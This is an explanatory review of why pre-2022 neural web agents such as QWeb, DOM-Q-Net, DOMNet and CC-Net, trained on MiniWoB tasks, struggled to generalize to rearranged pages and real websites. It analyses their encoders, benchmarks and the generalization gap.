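# Why learned web agents failed to generalize across layouts and real websites

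## Learned web agents before 2022, and the kinds of generalization

A web agent is a program that carries out an instruction by clicking and typing on web pages. Between 2017 and early 2022, researchers at Stanford, OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and the University of Toronto trained neural networks to do this, partly by imitating people and partly by trial and error. The best of these agents eventually succeeded nearly every time on small practice pages. They did far worse when experimenters rearranged a page or replaced it with a real website, and the researchers disagreed about why.

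### One task: booking a flight

Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) open *Learning to Navigate the Web* with the instruction "Book a flight from WTK to LON on 21-Oct-2016". The agent has to choose the right airport code in each of two menus, select the date in a date picker and press submit. It can fill the three fields in any order, but it can only submit the form once all three have a value. The page then changes to a list of flights, and the agent has to select the cheapest.

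Most of the agents worked from the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that a browser builds from the HTML. On the flight page, the form is a branch of that tree, and its labels, menus and button are the leaves. Each element has a tag for its type, a class name, usually some text, and often its screen coordinates. The instruction was often already split into fields (from, to, date), each with its value. At each step, the agent picked an element and either clicked it or typed in a string copied from the instruction. It didn't have to compose any text, but it still had many actions to choose from. In *DOM-Q-NET*, Jia, Kiros and Ba (2019) count up to 60 elements and 18 instruction words on the harder practice pages, which makes over 1,000 combinations at a single step.

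An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first page to success, failure or timeout. The agent follows a policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in the state s (the instruction plus the current page). Researchers trained the policy in two main ways, and several groups combined them. In behavior cloning, people perform the task while software records their clicks and keystrokes. Training then raises the probability of the action the person took in each recorded state by maximizing the sum of log π(a | s) over the recordings. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent acts on its own and receives a numerical reward r_t at each step t. Training maximizes the expected value of Σ γ^t r_t, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

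Most of the practice tasks give a reward only at the end, typically +1 for a correct result and −1 for anything else. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, call a reward sparse when it arrives only at the end and few action sequences earn it. For example, their version of the Alaska Airlines booking form has over 200 elements and takes at least 11 actions, and they put a random agent's chance of any positive reward below 10^-20.

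The standard score is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task. Even a small error rate per step lowers this score sharply on long forms. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each step right will finish an 11-step booking only about 57% of the time.

### The agents

Nearly all of this work used MiniWoB, a 2017 collection of small synthetic web tasks, or its 2018 extension, MiniWoB++. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced MiniWoB and a network that worked mainly from the page's pixels and was trained by cloning, then RL. DOMNet, from Liu and colleagues, took the DOM tree as input and was trained with workflow-guided exploration, which uses a few demonstrations to limit what the agent tries without training it to copy them. QWeb, from Gur and colleagues (2018), was trained by RL, in one version on forms that were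 mostly filled in at first and had more fields left blank as training went on. DOM-Q-Net, from Jia and colleagues, also used no demonstrations. Its graph neural network passes information between neighboring page elements.

The next agents were trained on generated websites. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to assemble practice websites for the agent from ready-made parts. Their follow-up, *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022), added parts taken from real sites. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) trained CC-Net, the last agent in this period, with both cloning and RL, using mouse and keyboard actions and 2.4 million human demonstrations.

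### Five steps away from the training page

"Generalization" covers very different demands on these agents. Suppose an agent was trained on the flight form above. Experimenters can move away from that form in five steps, each removing something the agent could have relied on.

1. A new instruction on the same page. The form stays as it was, but the airports and the date are new. Gur and colleagues count more than 14 million possible instructions for the practice version of this task, with a vocabulary of over 1,700 words, and Humphreys and colleagues put the task's possible permutations at over 1.9 billion. Storing an answer for every instruction is out of the question.

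2. A new arrangement of the same elements. The destination menu now sits above the origin menu, or the date picker has moved to the other side. Every label and tag is the same as before. An agent that learned "the origin is the first menu" will now put WTK in as the destination. Liu and colleagues added two form-filling tasks to MiniWoB++ in which the field order or the layout varies at random.

3. A new page made of familiar parts. The agent has never trained on this flight form, but it has met the date field on one page, the airport box on another and the navigation bar on a third. Researchers call such parts primitives. The flight-booking test site in the 2021 paper by Gur and colleagues is of this kind: the site itself never appears in training, though the training sites draw on the same stock of primitives.

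4. A new website. A different airline's programmers wrote this form. The origin box has the label "Leaving from", the date opens as a two-month calendar, and the class names follow some other convention. No part of it need match anything from training.

5. A live website that changes. This is the airline's site as the company serves it today, with current flights and prices, perhaps a pop-up that was not there yesterday, and a redesign next spring.

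The fifth step, working on a live site, differs from the fourth because a page can come from a real company and still never change. When Liu and colleagues used the Alaska Airlines form, they replaced the server behind it with a short stand-in script and fixed the date at March 1, 2017. Shi and colleagues recorded the traffic of real sites and replayed it offline because of what they call the "transience of the web". These choices were sensible for a repeatable experiment, but they removed the changes that make a live site difficult. In 2022, Gur and colleagues complained that with the earlier methods, somebody would have to retrain the agent every time an airline updated its site.

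The steps differ in size, and a single test can combine several of them, since a new website nearly always brings a new arrangement too. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to state what a test covers. ("Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test cases.) It uses "context" for whatever stays fixed within an episode but differs between episodes, which in the flight example is the instruction, the layout and the site. An experiment uses one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and the claim it can support depends on how the two sets differ. The test is comparatively mild if a random generator draws both sets from the same pool, as it usually does for new instructions, but a second airline's website does not come from such a pool. Kirk and colleagues conclude that zero-shot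 generalization is a class of problems and that researchers have to say which one they are working on.

Before 2022, readers usually had to infer from a paper's setup which kind of generalization it tested. Later benchmarks made some of these distinctions explicit. For example, Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset, measures generalization across tasks, websites and domains, according to *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (2023).

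### The generalization gap, and two ways to fail

For any of the five steps, the generalization gap is the success rate on training pages minus the success rate on unseen pages:

gap = S_train − S_unseen

(In the first step, "instructions" replaces "pages".) Kirk and colleagues define the gap using average reward instead of success rate. When the only reward is +1 or −1 at the end of an episode, the average reward is 2S − 1, where S is the success rate, so the gap in reward is twice the gap in success rate.

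Rearranging the formula gives S_unseen = S_train − gap, so an agent can do badly on a new flight form for two reasons. It may never have learned to complete the training form, or it may have learned that form but been unable to transfer the skill. Suppose one agent completes 96% of episodes on the training form and 40% on a rearranged one, a gap of 56 points, while a second completes 12% and 10%. The second agent's gap is only 2 points, but it rarely completes either form. Kirk and colleagues warn about this problem, noting that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. They add that the gap also misleads when the test cases are easier or harder than the training ones, and they recommend reporting it alongside test performance rather than instead of it.

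An experiment on video games shows that this matters in practice. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games and compared rules for choosing which level to practice next. The rule that shrank the gap most also lowered performance on the training levels so much that it was not worthwhile overall.

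The same paper gives a useful account of how transfer fails. An agent can learn to recognize which training level it is in and then play a routine specific to that level. Its training score will be excellent. Put it in a new level that starts out looking like an old one, and it will run the old level's routine into a wall. Garcin and colleagues measure this habit as the mutual information (MI) between the policy and the identity of the level, roughly how much the agent's behavior gives away about which level it is in. They rely on a bound from earlier work:

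gap ≤ √(2D² × MI / |L|)

Here the gap is in units of reward, |L| is the number of training levels, and D is the width of the range in which the expected reward can lie. The bound is tighter when there are more training levels and when the policy depends less on telling them apart. It assumes that training and test levels come from the same distribution, so it could apply to freshly drawn instructions or randomly drawn layouts, but it guarantees nothing about another airline's website. A web agent with the same habit would learn which element to click on a given page without learning what makes it the right one. *Navigating WebAI* (2024) reports a similar problem in previous models, which tended to memorize target elements without understanding the structure of the HTML.

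Failure to generalize is different from failure to learn the training task. Gur and colleagues report that the earlier demonstration-based methods produced no successful episodes on the flight-booking practice task. Such an agent has no skill to transfer, so its failure on another flight form would not be evidence of poor generalization across layouts or websites.

Behavior cloning makes it somewhat harder to separate failing to learn a task from failing to generalize. A cloned network can predict the demonstrators' clicks very well and still fail the task on the same page. Liu and colleagues point out that demonstrations cover only a small slice of the states a website can be in. If no demonstrator ever picked the wrong month, the recordings don't show how to get back to the right one, so an agent that makes this mistake has no example to follow, even on a page it trained on. People call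 this overfitting, and it is a kind of failure to generalize, but it happens before any of the five steps. Success rate on the training pages is therefore the fair test of whether an agent learned its training task, and accuracy at predicting human clicks is a poor substitute.

### Four competing explanations

Researchers at the time explained these failures differently. Humphreys and colleagues thought earlier work mainly lacked human data. They collected about 6,300 hours of demonstrations, compared with 17 hours in the 2017 study. If they are right, more recordings of the same tasks should raise success without a new architecture or new kinds of pages. Liu and colleagues also thought that cloning from a few demonstrations leads to overfitting, but they concluded that agents should use the demonstrations only to guide exploration instead of copying them.

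Gur and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that relying on demonstrations cannot work for the open web, because nobody can record one for every website and the sites keep changing. They think the agents failed to generalize because they were trained on too few kinds of page, and they propose training on a very wide variety. If they are right, an agent trained without demonstrations should be able to handle an unseen flight form, provided its training pages varied enough.

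A third explanation is that these agents had little chance to learn English, and they needed some knowledge of it to match a box labeled "Origin" to an instruction field called "from". DOM-Q-Net learned all its word representations from scratch on the practice tasks. CC-Net had a vocabulary of 370 words and mapped all other words to 1,000 shared slots. *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* (2022) argues for pretraining, which means training on a large general text corpus before any training on web tasks, and holds that it reduces the need for specialized architectures. OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent, whose computer-use part had the codename "World of Bits 2", also starts from a pretrained model. Issa Fulford of OpenAI says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* that the model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before RL begins.

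The remaining possible cause is the reward. Gur and colleagues argue that when the reward comes only at the end of an episode, the agent learns nothing from most attempts at the flight form, because nearly all of them fail and every failure gets the same score. They proposed partial credit for each correct field and easier starting points. If the reward was the obstacle, changes like these should first raise the success rate on the training form. Whether they also improve the score on a second airline's form would have to be tested separately.

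## What changed from one MiniWoB page to the next

Most agents of this period learned on MiniWoB pages, so what they could learn depended on what changed from one page to the next. Each MiniWoB task has a page template, a short program that draws the web page and fills in new values for each attempt. Shi and colleagues needed only about 112 lines of code per task. The page is 160 pixels wide and 210 pixels high, a small part of a phone screen.

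### How a template makes a page

*Creating a Custom Environment*, a tutorial from the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that now maintains MiniWoB++, contains a complete toy task. At the start of each episode, the template picks a whole number from 2 to 5 and writes an instruction to click "Hello" that many times and then click "Submit". The page always has a Hello button, a Submit button and a counter, in that order. Pressing Submit ends the episode, with a positive reward if the count is right and −1 if it is wrong.

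This task has only four possible instructions. An agent could succeed on all of them by pressing the first button the required number of times and then pressing the second, without using the labels. If somebody swapped the two buttons, that agent would press Submit with the counter at zero and fail every time.

The real tasks have more possible values, but many of them work the same way. In the login task, the agent enters a username and a password and presses a button. The example instructions on the Farama Foundation's *login-user* page include the username "karrie" with the password "AU", "vina" with "US" and "keneth" with "91YP". The rest of the wording is identical in every example. The form always has a username box, a password box and a login button, with the same tags, nesting and labels. An agent that types the username into the first box and the password into the second will log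 in every time.

Some templates change more than the values. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments List*, the tasks click-button and click-widget generate a new form for each episode, and the agent has to find the right button or widget on it. Liu and colleagues also added a few tasks in which the form's arrangement changes. But a page can vary only in the ways that the template's author programmed, and about a hundred lines of code can produce little of the variety found among real websites.

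Researchers normally tested an agent by running the same template again with new random numbers, so how new the test episodes were depended on the task. The toy task above would keep repeating its four instructions. A simplified version of the date-picking task uses only dates in December, so it has at most 31 possible dates, and an agent would probably see all of them in training. Agents faced unseen instructions only in tasks with very many possible values, where a random draw would rarely repeat an instruction and so nobody had to hold any out on purpose.

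### Scores from 2017 to 2019

The first agents did badly even on the templates they trained on. Shi and colleagues measured success relative to human performance. Random actions scored 20.8%, and the network scored 24.8% after behavior cloning and 34.8% after further training with RL. Random actions scored this high partly because some tasks are very simple. In one, the agent has to click the only button on the page, and in another it has to click the correct one of two buttons.

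Behavioral cloning scored 4 points above random clicking, and reinforcement learning added another 10. The 2017 agent still reached only about a third of the human level. It had mostly failed to learn its training tasks, so its scores are little evidence of how well it could generalize.

Two years later, Jia and colleagues reported that DOM-Q-Net reached 100% success on most of the tasks they tried. The basic version fell short on three: click-widget, social-media and email-inbox. It completed 86% of episodes on social-media, where the agent has to act on an entry in a feed. Another version, which used the instruction to decide which parts of the page to attend to, reached 100% on both social-media and click-widget. DOM-Q-Net also learned to operate a date picker, which earlier agents had failed to do even with demonstrations.

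Gur and colleagues found similar results with QWeb. It matched the best earlier scores on 11 simple tasks, and it solved two harder ones once they gave it a direct measure of the word overlap between the instruction and each page element. One of the harder tasks, social-media-all, takes 12 steps and has more than 7,000 possible values in its instructions and page elements.

The 34.8% and 100% scores come from different sets of tasks, because the later papers selected theirs. Jia and colleagues used tasks that an agent can complete by clicking page elements and typing words from the instruction, which excludes dragging a shape into a box or clicking a particular point in a drawing. When Humphreys and colleagues gathered the published scores in 2022, they found none for 16 of the 104 tasks they were using. Still, task selection can't explain all of the improvement, because DOM-Q-Net solved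 the date picker where its predecessors had failed.

The test episodes also came from the training templates. For each DOM-Q-Net score, Jia and colleagues ran 100 test episodes on the task at the end of training and averaged the results of four training runs. The score measures how reliably the agent handles new values on the kind of page it was trained on.

Some MiniWoB pages seem to have required little of an agent. The DOM-Q-Net paper notes that most MiniWoB tasks have a single correct routine, such as typing the query into the search box and then clicking the matching link. DOM-Q-Net solved most tasks without any representation of the instruction as a whole. For each element on the page, it received a number showing how closely the element's text matched some word in the instruction. The network could learn the routine for a task by trial and error and use the matching words only to find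 the target.

### Fourteen million instructions on one form

Results on the flight-booking task are the best evidence from this period that an agent could generalize to new instructions. Gur and colleagues used a version with only the initial form, so their agent had to enter the two airports and the date but not choose a flight.

QWeb never completed an episode in its basic form or with any single improvement. Adding both the word-overlap measure and a curriculum that started with easier versions of the task raised its success rate above 90%, and replacing the curriculum with partial credit for correct fields raised it to 100%. Another version, trained on instructions generated by a second network, reached 99% on the original task even though about 4% of those instructions were wrong.

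With 700 airports for the origin and 700 for the destination, there are 490,000 pairs, and 29 dates are enough to take the number of possible instructions past 14 million. QWeb did generalize across instructions, because it learned to enter whatever airport the instruction named in the right place, and it did so without errors in the tests.

All 14 million instructions use the same form, so they all test the same three associations: the "from" value goes in one box, the "to" value in another, and the date in the date picker. Adding another 300 airports would more than double the number of instructions, but it wouldn't test whether the agent could find the origin box on a different page.

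An agent that always puts the origin in the first box and an agent that looks for the label "origin" will both score 100% on the training form, however many instructions the experimenters try. Testing them on a different form is the only way to distinguish them, so QWeb's score doesn't show which kind QWeb was.

MiniWoB++ itself contains a second flight form, adapted from the American Airlines website. The fields in Farama Foundation's *book-flight* page, which describes the full original task, differ considerably from those in Farama Foundation's *flight.AA* page:

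| Synthetic flight task | American Airlines form |
|---|---|
| from | Departure City |
| to | Destination City |
| date | Departure Month and Departure Day |
| criterion (cheapest or shortest) | no such field |
| no such field (the examples are all one-way) | One Way or Round Trip |
| no such field | Returning Month and Returning Day |

An agent trained only on the synthetic task has never entered a return date or handled the month and day separately. QWeb's word matching might have helped where a label on the new form shared a word with the instruction, but its 100% on the first form isn't evidence of that. The American Airlines task has separate training and test modes, but they differ only in their sets of instructions, so an agent trained and tested on it would also use only one form.

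Humphreys and colleagues argue that their agent, CC-Net, could not have memorized its tasks, because the tasks have far more variants than their dataset has demonstrations, and because details such as the starting position of the mouse also vary. This is a good argument that CC-Net didn't store an answer for each instruction. But the agent could still have learned where things are on each of the 104 kinds of page, because those positions often stay the same in every variant. The researchers also point out that training on many tasks together helped, which they would not expect if the agent had simply memorized the outputs for each task. That is better evidence of shared skills, though what it shows depends on how they measured the benefit.

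### One agent per task, with two exceptions

Researchers in this period who reported results on 20 tasks had usually trained 20 agents, one for each task. According to Gur and colleagues, the two earlier demonstration-based methods used separate demonstrations for each task, about 200 per task in the 2017 study. For their main results, Jia and colleagues trained DOM-Q-Net separately on each of 23 tasks. An agent that could log in and an agent that could use a search engine had the same design but different weights, and each was trained only on its own task's pages.

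Jia and colleagues then trained one DOM-Q-Net on nine tasks at once, and they believed it was the first RL agent to solve several MiniWoB tasks together. The agent took one action in each task in turn, and the network learned from a shared memory of all its experience. It needed about 63,000 frames (observed steps) to solve all nine tasks, or 7,000 per task, while nine separate agents needed about 127,000 in total.

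The reduction in frames varied by task. The login and checkbox tasks each took about 40,000 fewer frames, while a simple task like finding a file in a folder tree had a much smaller reduction. With two hard tasks added, social-media and search-engine, the shared agent needed 319,000 frames for all eleven, compared with 477,000 for separate agents. The hard tasks also took fewer frames when the agent trained on them alongside the nine easier ones than when it trained on only those two.

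These results show that experience on one page can help an agent learn another. A plausible reason is that the network had to learn only once that an element whose text matches the instruction is often the one to click. But the agent practiced every task it was tested on, so the experiment measured how quickly it learned those tasks. To measure transfer to an unseen task, Jia and colleagues would have had to train the agent on eight tasks and test it on the ninth without practice. An agent could learn the ninth task twice as fast as usual and still fail it completely before any practice.

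CC-Net extended the same idea to one agent trained on all 104 tasks. Humphreys and colleagues found that it performed much better than separately trained agents that had seen the same number of frames of each task. This again compares learning speed, although they call it transfer between tasks. They trained only once per condition, but the agreement with DOM-Q-Net makes a chance result less likely.

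CC-Net never scored on the terminal task, in which the agent has to find and delete a file by typing commands, even though it had trained on that task and could solve others that require pressing individual keys. Its developers could not explain why. The task may have been too hard to learn, since most of their human participants had also needed training for it. But being able to type was evidently not enough, which is a reason to be cautious about how far CC-Net's skills carried over.

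### Testing on tasks left out of training

No agent of the period seems to have been tested on a MiniWoB task it had not trained on. Agents trained separately for each task practiced that task before being tested on it. DOM-Q-Net's shared version was tested on the same tasks it trained on, and CC-Net trained on all 104 tasks. Humphreys and colleagues trained on 2.2 million demonstrations and set aside 310,000 for testing, but they split the demonstrations by episode, so the same task could appear in both sets.

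The benchmark's designers had apparently planned a stricter test. The Farama Foundation lists 18 tasks that were intended as a hidden test set and were not originally available on OpenAI's website. They include buying a ticket, ordering food from a menu, finding a contact in a phone book and creating a calendar event. The ticket task would have been an interesting test for an agent that had learned to book flights. Others, such as clicking numbers in ascending order, would have tested whether the agent could follow a new rule as well as use a new page.

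Many later researchers continued to test agents on the tasks used for training. *SeeClick* (2024) trains on 50 successful recordings of each task and tests on 50 new random variants of the same task, which it describes as standard practice. The 576 test cases in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) have no content in common with the training cases, which is a stricter separation than drawing new random numbers, but they come from the same three groups of tasks.

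*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) tests reliability on "held-out goals", which are new variants of trained tasks, and transfer on "held-out tasks", which the agent never practiced. The agent first imitated a larger language model and then trained with RL, and this combination improved success by over 30% on both tests. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trains its agent on copies of larger web applications, such as a shop and a forum, and uses MiniWoB only for testing, with 625 test cases.

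These experiments show that researchers can use MiniWoB to test transfer to unseen tasks. They are not evidence of how well QWeb or DOM-Q-Net would have transferred, because only the newer agents start from pretrained language models.

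## How the agents read a page and chose an element

QWeb's perfect score on its training form doesn't show how it found the right box. The design of an agent's network rules out some explanations, because the agent can use only the information that its encoder passes on. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the page into lists of numbers, called embeddings.

Empty text boxes are hard for an agent to tell apart because they contain no text and often share the same tag and class. People recognize a box by the label beside it, so an encoder needs some way to connect the two. The four main encoders of 2017 to 2019 used distances on the screen, the structure of the HTML, or both.

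### World of Bits: a picture and a grid

The 2017 network from Shi and colleagues used an image of the page as its main input. A convolutional network slid small filters across the pixels and responded to local patterns, such as the outline of a button. The researchers added a word-overlap map, which marks where the page's text shares words with the instruction. The network then chose where to click on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each 8 pixels wide on MiniWoB's 160-pixel page.

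This agent chose a cell of the screen to click, not an element. Its filters could respond to a button wherever it appeared, but if the button moved to another cell, the agent had to choose that cell instead.

### DOMNet: neighbors on the screen and in the tree

DOMNet, from Liu and colleagues, chose among the page's elements. Its encoder joins four embeddings for each element:

- The base embedding describes the element itself, including its tag, classes and text.
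- The spatial embedding is the sum of the base embeddings of all elements within 30 pixels.
- The tree embedding describes the element's relatives in the HTML. For each pair of elements, the encoder finds the lowest element that contains both and takes its depth, counted from the top of the tree. It uses cutoffs of 3, 4, 5 and 6 to form four groups of relatives, transforms their base embeddings, and keeps the largest value in each position.
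- The match embedding is the sum of the embeddings of the element's words that also appear in the instruction.

The rest of the network uses attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes. It first summarizes the page and uses that summary to weight the parts of the instruction. It then uses both to compute a probability for each element. After selecting an element, it selects whether to click or type and, if typing, which part of the instruction to type.

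The spatial embedding depends on the screen layout, and the tree embedding on how the elements are nested. The match embedding depends on neither, but it gives little direct help with an empty box because the matching word is in the neighboring label. The box receives the label's base embedding but not its match embedding, so later layers have to detect that the label matches the instruction.

Adding the neighbors also loses their direction, so a label to the left of a box contributes the same numbers as a label below it. If the rows of a form are close together, the "From" and "To" labels may both lie within 30 pixels of both boxes, and the two boxes will then have nearly the same sum.

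### QWeb: a list of elements and a score for shared words

QWeb, the agent built by Gur and colleagues, flattens the DOM tree into a list of elements. For each element, it averages the word embeddings in the attributes and adds information about words shared with the instruction. It then passes the list through a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the list forward and backward so that the output for each element also depends on the elements before and after it. The paper names attributes such as tag, name, text, id and class, but not screen position.

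QWeb then compares every element with every field of the instruction to build a table of similarities. It uses this table to compute Q-values, which estimate the future reward for each action. It computes separate values for choosing each element, for clicking or typing there, and for typing a particular field's value into that element.

The version that solved flight booking also had a "shallow" encoding made of simple word comparisons, including Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The field name "from" has a similarity of 1 with the label "From", 1/2 with "Leaving from" and 0 with "Origin". The encoding also included these scores for an element's siblings, the elements with the same parent in the tree, so a matching label can help the agent identify the text box beside it in the HTML.

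QWeb combines the two estimates as follows:

Q = (1 − g) × Q_deep + g × Q_shallow

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns in training, with separate values for choosing an element and for typing. These values don't change from page to page, so QWeb cannot give the word comparisons more weight if an unfamiliar layout makes the LSTM's estimates unreliable.

### DOM-Q-Net: messages along the tree

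DOM-Q-Net, from Jia and colleagues, starts with a local embedding of each element's tag, class, text and state, plus its best word match with the instruction. It then passes information along the links between parents and children in the DOM tree. At each step, element i receives a message from its direct neighbors N(i) and updates its embedding:

m_i = Σ W e_k, summed over all k in N(i)

new e_i = GRU(e_i, m_i)

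W is a learned matrix, and the GRU is a small network that combines the old embedding with the message. Information travels one link per step. The researchers used three steps for every task except social-media, where they used seven. A third, global embedding summarizes the page by taking the largest value in each embedding position across all the page's elements.

An action consists of an element, a word from the instruction and a mode (click or type), and DOM-Q-Net values the three separately:

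Q(s, a) = Q(s, a_dom) + Q(s, a_token) + Q(s, a_mode)

With 60 elements and 18 words, the network needs only 80 values instead of one for every combination. But the formula means that the best word doesn't depend on the chosen element. Suppose two boxes are empty and the agent can correctly type either WTK into the first or LON into the second. Let each correct pair be worth 1 and each wrong pair 0. The two correct pairs total 2 and the two wrong pairs total 0. But the formula makes these totals equal, because each is the sum of the same four values for the boxes and words (plus the same values for the mode), so no set of values fits.

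The agent can avoid this conflict by always filling the boxes in the same order, since the encoder also records which elements the agent has already changed. That routine could be specific to the training page, but it doesn't have to be. QWeb doesn't need a fixed order to avoid the conflict, because it has a separate value for typing each field into each element.

### A label that moves from 20 to 45 pixels

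Suppose a form has a "From" label that ends at pixel 50, counted from the left, and a text box that runs from pixel 70 to pixel 130, so the gap between them is 20 pixels. A designer then moves only the label, so that it ends at pixel 25 and the gap grows to 45 pixels. The HTML doesn't change.

For the World of Bits network, the marked text is now about three grid cells further from the box. An agent that had learned to click 30 pixels to the right of the matching label used to hit pixel 80, inside the box, but would now hit pixel 55, in the empty gap. An agent that had learned to click near pixel 80 would still succeed on this page, but it could fail if the designer moved the box instead of the label.

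After the redesign, the label is 45 pixels from the box, beyond DOMNet's 30-pixel limit, so the box's spatial embedding no longer includes it. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the label's is (1, 0), and the box's only other neighbor is an icon with (0.2, 0.6). The sum of the neighbors' embeddings was (1.2, 0.6) before the redesign and is (0.2, 0.6) afterward. Moving the label from 20 to 29 pixels away would not have changed the sum. The tree embedding still connects the label with the box because the HTML is the same.

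If a redesign changes how a page looks but not its HTML, QWeb and DOM-Q-Net receive the same input, so their choices can't change. They are vulnerable when the programmer rearranges the HTML, even if the page looks the same. *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (Kil, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that a label and its field may be far apart in the HTML even when they belong together.

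Suppose the label and the box have the same parent, a row of the form. A message from the label reaches the box in two steps, up to the row and then down. If a programmer puts the label and the box in separate containers within the row, the path becomes four links long, and the label's text does not reach the box in three steps, though seven would be enough. If every row has this structure and the boxes have the same attributes, two empty boxes will get identical embeddings and values, so DOM-Q-Net cannot distinguish the origin box from the other.

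DOMNet has a similar weakness, because it counts depth from the top of the page. Two extra containers around the whole form would move every pair of elements in it two levels deeper. A form on a real page may be more than six levels deep, and the four groups would then no longer distinguish a box's own label from another field's label.

| Change | World of Bits network | DOMNet | QWeb | DOM-Q-Net |
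|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label moves from 20 to 45 pixels away, same HTML | Picture and overlap map change | Label drops out of the spatial sum but stays in the tree groups | No change | No change |
| Label and box each get a container, same screen | No change | Label stays in the spatial sum and the tree groups | Order stays the same, but the label is no longer a sibling | Label is four links away, too far for three steps |
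| Two containers added around the form, same screen | No change | Label's tree depth changes | No change | Label is still two links away |

The table is based on the agents' designs and shows only what information reaches each network. Whether a trained agent would fail usually has to be inferred, because the agent may have learned to rely on information that the change left intact. For example, losing a spatial neighbor might have little effect on DOMNet if it had learned to use the tree. Tests on rearranged pages can show whether a particular agent fails. DOM-Q-Net's failure with the two identical boxes is an exception because it follows from the design alone.

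### Experiments that removed part of an encoder

Jia and colleagues tested the parts of DOM-Q-Net by removing them on two tasks. Without the messages between elements, the agent failed to learn click-checkboxes, where it must tick the boxes next to certain words. Many elements in that task have the same attributes, so the network can't tell them apart without context. With the messages but without the local and global embeddings, the agent learned more slowly than the full network. It therefore depended on the tree structure in at least one task. The researchers didn't change the nesting after training, so the agent's failure on differently nested pages is an inference.

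QWeb needed its shallow encoding for both flight booking and social-media-all. Gur and colleagues say that QWeb couldn't solve social-media-all by looking at a single element and had to consider that element's siblings. But the shallow encoding includes both word overlap and sibling information, and they didn't test the two separately, so the experiment can't show how much QWeb relied on the arrangement of siblings.

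The evidence is weaker for DOMNet because Liu and colleagues didn't test it without its spatial or tree embeddings. They compared it with the 2017 system, training both with cloning followed by RL, and DOMNet did better on most tasks. They call this a rough measure of the architecture's contribution. The two agents also differed in how they clicked and how many demonstrations they learned from (only 10 per task for DOMNet).

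Four of DOMNet's developers did test spatial context in a related study of real home pages, *Mapping natural language commands to web elements*. Pasupat, Jiang and colleagues (2018) collected 51,663 commands for 1,835 pages and held out some pages for testing. Each command called for a single element. One of their models compared an embedding of the command with an embedding of each element and its direct neighbors above, below, left and right. It chose the correct element 56.05% of the time. Removing the neighbors raised its accuracy slightly, to 58.87%, while removing the elements' text reduced it to 23.62%. For a second model, removing the neighbors made almost no difference.

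These models still needed context. When they failed at reasoning about other elements or positions, the most common cause was a text box that the command identified by its nearby label. Pasupat and colleagues conclude that finding the relevant neighbor among many kinds of context is hard. This result is a reason to doubt that adding neighbors was enough for real pages, though it doesn't prove that DOMNet's 30-pixel sum, which is a different method, was useless.

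Kil and colleagues had more success in 2024 with a pretrained language model. They gave it the text of the five elements closest to each candidate, ordered by distance, however far away they were. A label that moved from 20 to 45 pixels away would stay in the list if it was still among the five closest. On new tasks in Mind2Web, the model's first choice was correct 37.3% of the time, compared with 25.4% without the neighbors. Random elements made the results worse than no added elements, so the benefit came from nearby text, not extra text in general.

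Adding the neighbors' text and appearance raised the full system's accuracy at choosing elements from 42.0% to 47.0% on new tasks, but only from 30.7% to 32.7% on held-out websites. The difference between the two tests grew from 11.3 to 14.3 points, so a lack of spatial context doesn't explain why new websites were harder.

CC-Net provides some evidence that the encoder was not to blame for failures on MiniWoB itself. Humphreys and colleagues gave it a picture and a plain list of DOM elements and found no need for a specialized network such as DOM-Q-Net's. Removing the list reduced performance by 75%, while removing the picture did less harm. This was true even for tasks with drawn shapes, because MiniWoB's DOM contains a clean description of the shapes. The researchers acknowledge that such descriptions aren't available in general.

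### Typing only words from the instruction

An agent could find the correct box and still be unable to fill it in. DOMNet could type only a field's value or consecutive words from the instruction, and QWeb could type only a field's value. DOM-Q-Net typed one word at a time. If the instruction said "21-Oct-2016" and a box accepted only "10/21/2016", none of these agents could produce the right text, however good its encoder was. They could enter the date only if the page offered another way, such as a date picker.

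Partly because of this restriction, DOMNet could attempt only 40 of the 80 tasks in the public MiniWoB collection. Some of the other 40 required dragging or drawing rather than free typing.

CC-Net could also press individual keys, but it normally received a list of strings to enter. When Humphreys and colleagues took the list away, the agent still did surprisingly well. It had learned from the human recordings to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the text box. This works in MiniWoB because the instruction is on the screen, but an airline's website doesn't show the user's instruction.

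A version of CC-Net that acted directly on DOM elements did worse than the version that used a mouse and keyboard. But the DOM version couldn't drag, highlight text or click a particular point in a drawing, and the human recordings didn't fit its actions, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of action transfers better to a new layout. One clear advantage of choosing an element is that the click still lands on it when it moves.

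### From 28 elements to more than 1,000

The early encoders also chose from far fewer elements than a real page has. Liu and colleagues say most MiniWoB pages have about 10 to 50 elements. Kil and colleagues give an average of 28 elements per page for MiniWoB++ and 1,135 for the real pages in Mind2Web. With those averages, picking an element at random would be correct about 3.6% of the time on MiniWoB++ and 0.09% on Mind2Web.

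Some agents couldn't have processed a page of that size without changes. Gur and colleagues limited QWeb to 100 elements on the flight form, and DOM-Q-Net had a maximum of 160. With those limits, a page with 1,135 elements would lose at least 86% of them before the agent made any choice. The researchers could have raised the limits, but that would have required more computation and probably more training.

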